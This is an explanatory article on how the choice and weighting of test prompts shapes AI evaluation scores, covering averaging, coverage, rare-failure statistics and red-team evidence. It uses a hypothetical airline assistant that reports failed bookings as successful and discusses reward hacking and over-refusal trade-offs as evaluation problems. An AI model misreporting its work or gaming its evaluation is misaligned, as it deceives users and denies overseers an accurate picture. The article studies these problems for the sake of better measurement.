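# How the choice of test prompts decides what an AI evaluation score values

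## Prompt sets, graders and averages

An AI evaluation is a test of how an AI model behaves. An evaluator gives the model a collection of inputs, grades each output and usually averages the grades into one number. Most evaluations test large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and produce text, code or commands to other software in response to a request. The request, with any accompanying documents or instructions, is called the prompt, and the whole collection of prompts is the prompt set. Developers publish the scores when they release a model, and buyers compare them. The choice of prompts determines how much each kind of success or failure counts towards the score.

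### From one prompt to one number

Suppose an airline wants to test an assistant that handles customers' requests. One prompt in the set asks it to move a Tuesday flight to Friday. The assistant looks up the reservation, changes it and writes back to the customer. A grader compares what happened with what should have happened and records 1 for success or 0 for failure. The airline repeats this for every prompt and averages the grades to get the aggregate score.

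The grader can be a program, another language model or a person. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the strengths and weaknesses of each. A program can check the airline's database for a Friday reservation. It is quick and cheap and always gives the same answer the same grade, but it may fail a good answer that arrives in an unexpected form, and it judges tact poorly. A language model used as a grader (an "LLM judge") can handle free-form answers, usually with a rubric that specifies what an answer must contain to reach each level of quality. It costs more than a program, its grades can change from one run to the next, and someone has to check them against human grades. Grades from human specialists are the most trusted, but they are slow and expensive to get.

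Models rarely answer the same way twice, so evaluators often run a prompt several times and need a rule for combining the attempts into one grade. Suppose an airline's assistant succeeds at a certain request three times out of four. If the airline averages the attempts, the grade is about 0.75. With three independent tries, the same assistant has about a 98% chance of passing if one success is enough, but a 42% chance if all three must succeed. Anthropic recommends requiring only one success for tools where one good result is enough, and requiring every attempt to succeed where customers expect reliable service every time.

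Evaluators also choose how to combine the grades across prompts, and headline scores are usually means. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the United States, Britain and Japan.

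### Averaging over prompts and averaging over categories

Sort the *n* prompts of a set into categories, with *n*ₖ prompts in category *k*. The mean grade is then

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i = \sum_{k} w_k s_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{n_k}{n}$$

Here $g_i$ is the model's grade on prompt $i$, $s_k$ is its mean grade within category $k$, and the weight $w_k$ is that category's share of the prompts. The weights add up to 1. The right-hand sum only regroups the terms of the plain average, so the plain average applies these weights even if no one has sorted the prompts into categories or written the weights down.

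Suppose the airline's set has 60 prompts about new bookings, 30 about changes and 10 about refunds, and the assistant's mean grades on them are 0.95, 0.80 and 0.40 respectively. The score is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.85.

This method is called averaging over prompts, or micro-averaging. Averaging over categories, or macro-averaging, takes the mean grade within each category and then averages those means, so each of *K* categories has a weight of 1/*K*. With the same grades, the assistant now scores (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.40) / 3, or about 0.72. Each refund prompt counts six times as much as each booking prompt, because there are ten refund prompts and sixty booking prompts, and each group makes up a third of the score.

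Evaluators who don't choose how to average scores get their software's default. In lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source program for running tests on language models, the default is to average over prompts, so larger subjects count for more. Its documentation page, *Groups & Benchmarks*, gives the example of one subject with 200 questions and another with 50, which are scored as if all the questions were in a single file. The page names MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a widely used collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, as a test that people score this way. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) lists 268 prompts for world history, 165 for college biology and 116 for US foreign policy. The default therefore gives world history 2.3 times the weight of foreign policy, a ratio that probably no one has argued for.

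*Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), a work on multilingual training data, uses a mixed form of averaging. It averages over the tests within each category and then equally across categories, so that a category doesn't gain weight just because it has more tests. Even with equal weights, whoever draws the boundaries between categories decides how much each test counts.

Evaluators also need to specify the population a score applies to. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the evaluator has seen only a sample of that universe. Even a good estimate of it applies only to questions similar to those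 in the set. The airline's target distribution, the population of situations it wants to draw a conclusion about, is the requests its customers will make, including the awkward ones. If the test prompts don't resemble those requests, using more prompts of the same kind will not help.

### Where prompts come from

Few prompt sets are random samples from a target distribution. Many builders choose at least some prompts because they are readily available, and what is available depends on the source. Statisticians call this practice convenience sampling, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, lists it among the ways benchmark builders choose their items.

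Exam questions are the easiest test prompts to collect and grade. Wolfe's *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark* recounts that graduate and undergraduate students gathered MMLU's questions from free online sources, including practice material for professional licensing. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, names the GRE, an entrance test for American graduate schools, and the USMLE, the American medical licensing exam, as typical sources. Exam questions come with an answer key, and a program can grade a multiple-choice answer by matching the letter. Benchmarks built this way therefore contain many questions that have one short right answer and come from school and professional subjects with published exams. Work that isn't tested in this way, such as calming an angry passenger, hardly appears.

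Crowd workers, whom online platforms pay for small tasks, can write questions to order. They are affordable in large numbers and suited to questions that a non-specialist can write quickly and check against a public page. Sets written this way therefore contain many encyclopaedic facts. *LLMs4All* gives the example of HotpotQA, a crowd-written set with Wikipedia as its domain. Questions from trivia websites, another source in the same review, also tend to test such facts and take even less effort to obtain.

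Experts can write questions that crowd workers cannot, but they are expensive, so the sets stay small. GPQA, a test in biology, physics and chemistry, drew on 61 specialists who held or were working towards doctorates. For each question, two other specialists checked the answer and three experts from other fields tried to solve it with web access. The main version has 448 questions. Expert-written sets tend to include too many problems on which experts agree, because graders need an agreed standard to judge responses against. *Xpertbench* (2026) collects tasks from professionals' own work, with no more than three from each person, and keeps only those with clearly definable criteria for success. This excludes tasks that rest on subjective preference, as much professional work does.

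Logs of real use are valuable because they contain requests that people actually wanted answered. IFBench, a test of whether models obey precise instructions, takes prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, and adds requirements that a short program can verify. But raw logs contain too many everyday requests from people who already use the product, and few emergencies. Anthropic advises teams to begin with 20 to 50 tasks from real failures and, once a product is live, to look in the bug tracker and the support queue, but it also notes that user feedback is sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems. Prompts drawn from an airline's chat logs could therefore differ greatly from prompts drawn from its complaints file.

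Models can also write prompts, cheaply and in any quantity. In *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026) describe the usual defects as unrealistic, redundant or out-of-scope examples. According to *DataPrep-Bench* (2026), training data generated by a model stays anchored in that model's habits unless outside knowledge is added. A test set written by a model therefore probably has too many of the tidy, fully specified requests that language models tend to write, and too few like the half-finished message a traveller types at a departure gate.

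Whatever the source of the questions, builders often filter them for difficulty, because a question that every model answers correctly cannot distinguish between them. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, removed the 5,886 original questions that most of a group of eight models answered correctly. BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles, replaced or hardened tasks until two reference models both scored below 70% on each. A filtered set over-represents whatever the models used for filtering did badly on at the time, and leaves out ordinary requests that they handled well.

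Ease of grading shapes nearly all of these sources. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automating grading creates pressure to measure qualities a machine can easily score, at the expense of the quality the evaluator cares about.

### Benchmarks, preference datasets and leaderboards

A benchmark, such as MMLU, is a prompt set and a grading method that other people can run on other models. Interactive tests, in which the model acts and receives feedback, also count as benchmarks if their tasks and scoring are specified well enough to reuse.

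A preference dataset contains prompts with two or more answers each, and a record of which answer a judge preferred. It needs no answer key. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stresses that the preferred answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and that all of them may be wrong. The judges may be professional annotators contracted by a data company, chatbot users who were shown two replies, or other models.

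The main use of such data is to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number for quality. In the standard design, which goes back to a statistical model of paired comparisons by Bradley and Terry, the probability that a judge prefers answer *a* to answer *b* on prompt *x* is

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,a) - r(x,b))}}$$

where *r* is the reward model's number. Equal numbers mean even odds; a lead of 2 means a probability of about 88%. Training adjusts *r* to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log *P* over all the comparisons. Since that too is an average over a prompt set, composition enters here just as it enters a benchmark score. Developers then have the language model write answers, score them with the reward model and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more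 likely. This procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

A leaderboard is a ranking of models, usually public and regularly updated. Some leaderboards combine benchmarks. The testing company Artificial Analysis merges nine evaluations into an index, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives a quarter of the weight to each of four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Other leaderboards have no fixed prompt set. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors type whatever they like, compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and vote. These votes have the same form as a preference dataset, but Arena is a leaderboard because it uses them to rank models.

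### What people do with the scores

The simplest use of an evaluation is to choose between models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* mentions decisions about what to procure and how to implement it, particularly where an organisation is short of time or expertise. A company with its own prompt set can also run it on each new model as it appears. Anthropic puts the work at days, compared with weeks for a company without one.

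Scores also inform release decisions. Before shipping a new version, a team can run a regression suite, a set of tasks that the old version already handled, and expect a pass rate near 100%. A drop means something has broken, but the suite can only detect problems in the behaviour it tests.

Evaluation scores have their most far-reaching effect when developers use them to steer training. Developers compare many trial versions of a model and keep the changes that raise their chosen scores, a practice called hillclimbing. Lambert describes laboratories that concentrate on a few key evaluations, many of them internal and unknown to the public, and adjust them to make small differences between training runs easier to see. A category's weight in the prompt set then becomes an incentive, because an improvement in a heavily weighted category raises the score more than the same improvement in a lightly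 weighted one.

### Prompt coverage and grading coverage

An evaluation can miss a failure in two ways, and the airline's assistant illustrates both. Suppose that when a booking fails because the flight is full or the payment does not go through, the assistant tells the customer that the booking succeeded.

If every flight in the test has free seats and every payment succeeds, the habit won't appear in the answers, and the airline's graders can't find it however careful they are. The prompt set lacks *prompt coverage* of this failure mode.

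Now suppose the set does include full flights, but the grader checks only that the assistant's closing message is polite and confirms the booking. An assistant that politely confirms a booking it never made would get full marks. This evaluation lacks *grading coverage*. A grader that looked in the database for the reservation would catch the failure. An evaluation needs both kinds of coverage, because a failure mode can lower the score only if the prompts trigger it and the grader detects it. In a survey of test designs, *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, Wang (2026) similarly writes that what counts as improvement depends on which tasks enter a benchmark and which outcomes earn credit.

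When Anthropic built tests of web search for its chatbot, it included questions that call for a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. If the tests had included only the first kind, a model that searched for everything would have scored perfectly. For grading, Raschka reports in *AA Intelligence Index* that the Artificial Analysis index counts one test of factual knowledge twice, with accuracy making up 10% of the total score and avoiding hallucinations (invented facts) making up 5%. If the test were graded only on accuracy, a confident wrong answer and "I don't know" would both score zero.

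An evaluator who has kept the full record of every answer can correct grading errors by marking the old answers again with a better grader. Fixing a gap in prompt coverage takes more work, because someone must first suspect a failure that the existing prompts don't test for, then write new prompts and run every model on them.

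## What the arithmetic of an average implies

The consequences of the score formula, S = Σ wₖsₖ, don't depend on the subject of the prompts. Suppose a company tests two assistants, A and B, on 70 coding prompts and 30 writing prompts to choose between them. Some of the company's users will also turn to the assistant in a crisis, such as when they are thinking of suicide. A handles 99% of those conversations well and B handles 50%, but the test set has no such prompts and nobody at the company knows either figure.

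| Category | Prompts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 70 | 80% | 82% |
| Writing | 30 | 60% | 60% |
| Users in crisis | 0 | 99% | 50% |
| Aggregate score | 100 | 74.0 | 75.4 |

B leads by 1.4 points, and the whole lead comes from coding.

### A category with no prompts

The crisis category has a weight of zero, so it adds 0 × 99 to A's score and 0 × 50 to B's. B would score 75.4 however well or badly it handled crises. In general, a one-point change in category *k* changes S by wₖ points, so when wₖ is zero, no change in that category affects S.

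A lack of grading coverage has the same effect. If the graders give every crisis answer the same mark, sₖ is constant, and differences in how models treat these users do not change S.

### Weights as exchange rates

Suppose a model loses one point in category *i* and gains *x* points in category *j*, with everything else fixed. S changes by −wᵢ + xwⱼ, which is zero when

$$x = \frac{w_i}{w_j}$$

The weight of category *i* divided by the weight of category *j* is therefore the number of points in *j* that offset one point in *i*. In the company's original set, a one-point gain in coding offsets a loss of 70/30, or about 2.3, points in writing.

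If the company adds three crisis prompts, A overtakes B. B's two-point lead on 70 coding prompts amounts to 1.4 extra successes, and each crisis prompt gives A an average of 0.49 extra successes. Two crisis prompts recover only 0.98, but three recover 1.47. On the resulting set of 103 prompts, A scores 74.73 and B scores 74.66.

With three crisis prompts, it takes 70/3, or about 23, crisis points to offset one coding point. B's coding lead is then worth about 47 crisis points, and A wins because it leads by 49 on crises. With two crisis prompts, the rate would be 35 to one, B's coding lead would be worth 70 crisis points, and B would win. With none, no improvement in crisis handling could offset the loss of one coding point. The company adopts one of these rates when it sets the number of prompts, though it may never have discussed any of them.

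Three prompts are enough to set how the average trades one kind of performance against another, but too few to measure performance reliably. The scores above are long-run averages. If the company runs each crisis prompt once, and the coding and writing scores match their long-run averages, A finishes ahead only about 49% of the time.

Economists have argued over the same arithmetic in indices that rank countries. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, proved that the weights in a weighted sum can only be rates of substitution, although index builders usually choose them to express importance. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated these rates for a United Nations index that combines income, education and life expectancy. In the 2010 version, a year of life expectancy counted the same as $0.51 of annual income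 per person in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The rate varies because that index multiplies its components; in a plain average it is constant. A defender of the index had called it incorrect to calculate such trade-offs at all, but Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that they are key properties of any composite index.

An exchange rate depends on the scale of measurement, as Munda and Nardo stress, whereas importance has no units. In AI evaluation the graders set the scale. Suppose they give at least half marks to any polite reply to a crisis prompt. A's crisis grade becomes 99.5 and B's becomes 75, so the gap shrinks from 49 points to 24.5. The company now needs six crisis prompts instead of three to put A ahead, although the models are the same and nobody has decided that crises matter less.

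A weighted sum also lets a model make up for any failure in one category with gains in another. With three crisis prompts in the set, B could go from handling half of all crises well to handling none, and 2.1 more points on coding would restore its score. Where weights are supposed to express importance, Munda and Nardo recommend ranking by majority, which means comparing two candidates in each category and adding up the weights of the categories each one wins. That would not help users in crisis here, because coding has a weight of 70 against 3 for crises, and the size of A's lead on crises would no longer matter.

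An evaluator can also calculate how far the weights must move to change the leader. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, calls this distance the sign-flip radius. If the company considers only coding and writing, all of coding's weight, 70 percentage points, must move to writing before B's lead disappears. If it also considers crises, moving 2.7 percentage points from coding to crises is enough. This second calculation, however, needs crisis results for both models. Huang's procedure labels a comparison "unsupported" when the target distribution includes a category in which either model has no results.

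Weights are not always the main difficulty. Huang applied the procedure to all 45 pairs of the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software. With every code repository given equal weight, 39 of the differences were too small or too uncertain to settle. Changing the weights materially affected only one of the other six.

### Rare failures

Suppose a model gives dangerous advice to one in every thousand users in crisis. Even if the company tested only crisis prompts, this failure would lower the score by only 0.1 points on average, and with 100 prompts the company would probably not see it at all. If a failure has probability *p* on each of *n* independent prompts, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. In this example, there is a 90% chance that the results look the same as those of a model that never gives dangerous advice.

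A clean result does rule out high rates. To find the limit, take the largest *p* that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an evaluator sees no failures in *n* prompts, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate *p* is below about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three, and it relies on ln(1 − *p*) being close to −*p* when *p* is small. At that confidence level, 100 prompts without a failure show that the rate is below about 3%, and showing that it is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

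Hanley and Lippman-Hand made the rule well known among doctors in 1983, in an article on whether everything is all right if nothing goes wrong. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, traces the rule back to 1975 in the medical literature and describes it as a regulatory requirement when a trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who assess medical trials, also raises the question of how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. The same question applies to AI evaluations, since the bound covers only failures the graders would have caught.

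The bound also applies only to the kind of situation the prompts come from. If one conversation in a thousand involves a crisis and the model mishandles a tenth of those, the failure occurs in one conversation in 10,000. An evaluator who samples conversations at random needs about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, while an evaluator who writes crisis prompts needs 29.

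### How much a clean result is worth

The rule of three gives an upper limit, but a buyer or regulator may want to know how far a clean result should change their mind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Kaur compares two hypotheses: the model's harm rate is an unacceptable *p*ᵤ, or it is a lower, acceptable *p*ₛ. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

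$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

Multiplying the prior odds of the unacceptable rate by Λ gives the new odds. A Λ of 1 is no evidence, and a Λ near 0 is strong evidence of safety. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests that models should refuse, has 520 prompts. If the unacceptable rate is 0.001 and the alternative is 0.0005, no failures on all 520 prompts gives a Λ of 0.77. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should then give the higher one a probability of about 44%.

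To bring the ratio down to a chosen threshold τ, an evaluator needs

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln\left[(1-p_u)/(1-p_s)\right]} \;\approx\; \frac{-\ln \tau}{p_u-p_s}$$

Kaur's figures for the case in which the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one are as follows.

| What a clean result should do to the odds | *p*ᵤ = 1 in 100 | *p*ᵤ = 1 in 1,000 | *p*ᵤ = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve them | 138 prompts | 1,386 | 13,862 |
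| Divide them by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Divide them by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The threshold depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as a needless delay needs the bottom row of the table. Kaur assumes that no one could run more than 100,000 independent prompts. With that many prompts, a clean result can halve the odds that the model is unsafe only if the unacceptable rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer harms, Kaur wants to rely on other kinds of evidence.

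Kaur wrote the paper partly to oppose the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, and the left-hand column supports Kaur's position. A clean run on AdvBench's 520 prompts divides the odds that a model's harm rate is 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 200 by almost 14. Kaur also argues that at such rates a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. But a single failure also favours the lower rate here, because even a model with that rate should fail two or three times in 520 prompts. If the candidate rates are instead 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, a single failure favours the higher rate by a ratio of 1.54.

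Comparing two models takes more prompts than putting an upper limit on one model's failure rate. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, an evaluator has a 23% chance of detecting the difference between a model with a 0.5% harm rate and one with a 1% harm rate. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance would take 3,679 prompts per model.

Evaluators can get more evidence from each trial by choosing prompts or attacks that separate safe models from unsafe ones. Let q₁ be the probability that a testing procedure draws harm from an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it draws harm from an acceptable one. Each clean result, meaning a trial that draws no harm, then provides |log₂[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]| bits of evidence, where one bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe. In Kaur's illustrative figures, a procedure that succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% against acceptable ones provides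 3.17 bits from one clean result. A fixed benchmark with rates of 0.001 and 0.0005 needs about 4,400 clean results to provide as much. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds of model provides no evidence, because it is equally likely to fail against either. Red-teamers usually report the attack success rate, which against an unsafe model would be 90% for both this attack and the procedure that provides 3.17 bits.

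An evaluator needs estimates of both probabilities to use this calculation. For q₁, Kaur recommends running the procedure on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. The calculation also depends on what counts as one trial. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred.

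These harm rates describe only the test prompts, which may be unlike the prompts a model receives in use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a scale where 1 means that the numerical representations of two texts point in the same direction, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of about 0.19 to one another and about 0.06 to the real queries. The ratio was roughly three to one whether Kaur represented prompts by their words or by a neural network's encoding. By two other measures, the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries.

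Finding no harm on one kind of prompt puts no upper limit on the rate of harm on another kind, unless something links the two. This is the zero-weight result restated in terms of probability. A set of harmful requests should differ from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which mostly records ordinary use, so the measured gap is weaker evidence against the benchmarks than it may look. Kaur found no large public collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with, so they may or may not resemble what attackers write. The harm rates in the calculations are assumptions, because developers publish few measured rates.

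### Near-duplicate prompts

The formulas for rare failures assume that prompts are independent. But benchmark builders often write prompts from templates or produce several versions of one question, and a model that fails one version will probably fail the others. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average number of prompts in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between results within a cluster. Kaur gives the example of clusters of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1. The design effect is then 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. As a rough guide, the rule of three then gives an upper bound on the harm rate of about 2% instead of 0.6%.

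Real benchmarks can be much more repetitive. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, derives about 45 questions from each of its rules, and results on questions from the same rule had a correlation of about 0.9. Its several thousand questions were therefore statistically equivalent to about 130 independent ones. Accounting for this raised the margin of error for a model scoring 75% from 1.2 points to 7.5. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, which groups prompts with similar meanings, found that the usual methods overstate the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

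Prompts with a common origin pose a related problem. If all three of the company's crisis prompts come from one helpline volunteer, they may reflect that volunteer's idea of a crisis. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that when each category has a single source, no analysis of the results can estimate how much scores would vary from one source to another. Duplicates don't change the exchange rate, though, because three copies of one crisis prompt have the same weight in the average as three different ones. A category can therefore have a large weight and very little evidence behind it.

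### Not counting a failure and not predicting it

S may predict crisis handling without counting it, just as a school algebra exam gives no marks for geometry even though pupils who do well in it are usually good at geometry too. Arithmetic settles whether S counts crisis handling, because it shows whether S changes when one model's crisis handling changes and the rest is held fixed. Whether S predicts crisis handling can only be found by measuring many models to see if those with high scores also tend to handle crises well, and the answer varies with the subject being predicted.

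Scores on capability tests predict one another well. *BenchScope* (2026) analysed 4,576 models' results on a six-benchmark leaderboard and estimated that the six scores carried about 1.7 independent signals. Leaving out one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, lost almost no information. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Model rankings on reasoning tests agreed with rankings on knowledge tests about as well as they agreed with rankings on other reasoning tests. Omitting one ordinary academic subject may therefore have little effect on how models rank.

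There is some similar evidence for safety. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) examined models' responses to MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages, and found that a single factor accounted for most of the pattern across types of harm. A model's refusals on one topic are then a fairly good predictor of its refusals on another.

Outside refusal, the correlations are weaker, and some are negative. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same stated safety concept, such as bias, often ranked models differently. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models acting as agents take dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and the models' scores on Arena. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave eight safety benchmarks to up to 192 models and needed three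 factors to describe the results. Strictness in refusing harmful requests was nearly unrelated to truthfulness. Models that scored higher on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, tended to score lower on a test that rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77).

Predictive links may not last, either. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), the correlation between capability and misaligned behaviour in agents was −0.45 across 21 models but 0.07 across 19 models added later. The samples are small, and the uncertainty range for all 40 models together included a value close to the original, so the link may have survived. But relying on it to judge the newer models would have been risky.

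Even a strong correlation has exceptions. Models with better coding scores might generally handle crises better, but the company would still be wrong to conclude from B's coding lead that B is safer.

### What optimisation does to a blind spot

Developers train and select models to raise their chosen scores, which changes where the remaining failures are. The simplest reason is that developers fix the failures they find in testing. Suppose a model has 100 failure modes, the tests cover half of them, and the developer fixes 90% of the covered ones. Fifty-five remain, and 50 of those, or 91%, are in the untested half, even though that half has not become any worse. This argument assumes only that fixes work mainly where there are tests, so it is weaker if a fix also removes similar failures elsewhere.

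A stronger claim is that optimising S makes untested behaviour worse. When a developer picks the highest-scoring of many trial versions, whether this happens depends on how the untested behaviour correlates with S across those versions. If crisis handling has no correlation with S, the chosen version will on average handle crises as well as the others. If the correlation is negative, it will on average handle them worse. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.7 between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. If both scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 models at refusing would be about 2.5 standard deviations above average on that score and, on average, about 1.75 below average at answering harmless requests. However, that correlation comes from many companies' models, and one developer's trial versions may show a different one.

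*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) derives the harm of an incomplete objective from limited resources. It models a world in which people value several attributes but give a machine an objective that includes only some of them. Increasing any attribute uses up a shared resource. If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective must be at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the machine could lower that attribute slightly and spend the freed resource on one in its objective. In the paper's example, a recommendation system optimises advertising revenue and engagement quality, while its designers also care about diverse content and the community's well-being. Total value rises at first, then levels off and falls as the system keeps optimising.

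Complete neglect is an extreme case. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) assumes that a model's behaviour responds partly to the evaluation and partly to what the developer really values. The model acts as if a category were worth λw + (1 − λ)v, where *v* is the category's true value, *w* is its weight in the evaluation and λ is the evaluation's share of influence. An untested category has a weight of zero, so the model treats it as worth only (1 − λ)v and puts too little effort into it. Suppose coding and crisis handling each have a true value of 1, the evaluation gives coding a weight of 1 and crises none, and λ is one half. If returns grow with the square root of effort, the model devotes 80% of its effort to coding and 20% to crises, although an even split would be best.

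Both models assume that effort put into one thing is unavailable for another. This is plausible for a fixed amount of training data or staff time, and for behaviours that conflict directly, such as refusing more and refusing less. It is much less plausible where one skill serves several purposes. If refusals across topics share a mechanism, as the MultiJail results suggest, training on tested topics should also improve refusals on untested ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result also requires the objective to stay fixed while optimisation continues. They show that people can gain from the machine if they keep revising its objective as neglected attributes decline. In an evaluation, this would mean adding prompts as new failures are found.

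Including every category doesn't remove the danger entirely. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine that can set two railway switches in four combinations. It values three of them as its designers do but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains collide. A test that tolerates disagreement on a quarter of the combinations would pass this machine, and a powerful optimiser with its values would cause the collision. The paper proves that if people regard no state of the world as perfect, a test that tolerates even one disagreement can pass a machine whose values lead to the worst outcome. The proof shows that such values exist but doesn't establish how often training would produce them.

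## Whether choosing prompts is a judgment of value

The mix of prompts fixes how much of one kind of performance makes up for a loss of another. Several philosophers and AI researchers conclude that choosing prompts involves a judgment of value, meaning a judgment about what is good, harmful or important rather than about how models behave. The argument has four steps:

1. People use an aggregate score to rank models as better or worse.
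2. The ranking depends on the weights of the categories.
3. No fact about the models determines the weights.
4. So whoever sets the weights decides what matters.

A score can be a plain description, though people also use scores to rank models. If an assistant averages 75.4 on a certain 100 prompts, that is a fact. Concluding that it is the better assistant is a value judgment. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2022) compares AI benchmarks with IQ tests and argues that "intelligence" is a thick concept, a term that describes and praises at once. "Health" is another. A ranking of models likewise describes how they behave and rates some of them as more successful.

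The ranking doesn't always depend on the weights. If one model does at least as well as another in every category, no weights can put it behind. In the earlier example of a company choosing between two assistants, B led on coding and tied on writing, so no mix of those two could put B behind A. The weights began to matter when the company added users in crisis, whom A handled better.

The third step holds as stated. Two evaluators can agree on every model's grade in every category and still disagree about how to weight the categories. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, point out that a plain average treats the prompts as a representative sample of a target distribution. They add that no distribution is correct for everyone, because the right one depends on what each user does with the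 model. This leaves open whether facts about users could settle the weights.

The choice of prompts determines how much each kind of situation counts in the score, and nobody can justify those weights without a judgment of value. But someone can set them without making one, by using whatever prompts are to hand, so choosing prompts is not always a judgment of value. The weights also don't determine what matters outside the score, since a crisis matters to the person in it whatever its weight.

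### Choosing a topic or weighing evidence

The best-known argument that science involves value judgments is about accepting hypotheses. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, observed that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. The strength required depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk.

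The choice of prompts at first seems a weaker case of value judgment, because it resembles the choice of a research problem. Rudner called the argument that scientists make value judgments when they select problems "utterly too frail", because opponents can answer that selecting a problem comes before the science. *Objectivity, value-free science, and inductive risk* (Hoyningen-Huene, 2023) similarly describes the ideal of value-free science as barring non-scientific values from judgments about how well evidence supports a claim, but allowing them in the choice of topic.

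Whether choosing prompts is only choosing a topic depends on what the evaluator then claims. If the company reports that B solved 82% of its coding prompts, coding was its topic. If it reports that B is the better assistant, the prompts are its evidence, and leaving out prompts about crises removes evidence that could have counted against B. Rudner's argument then applies to which prompts the company includes as well as to how many.

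Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that stronger claims based on a benchmark score have more requirements. To infer how a model will do on new items from the same source, an evaluator needs a large enough random sample that is independent of the model. To infer how well it performs a task in general, the evaluator also needs data that represent the task. To use the score for a decision, the evaluator needs a decision rule that reflects the value of the outcomes, treats subgroups fairly and has no bad effects on the wider system.

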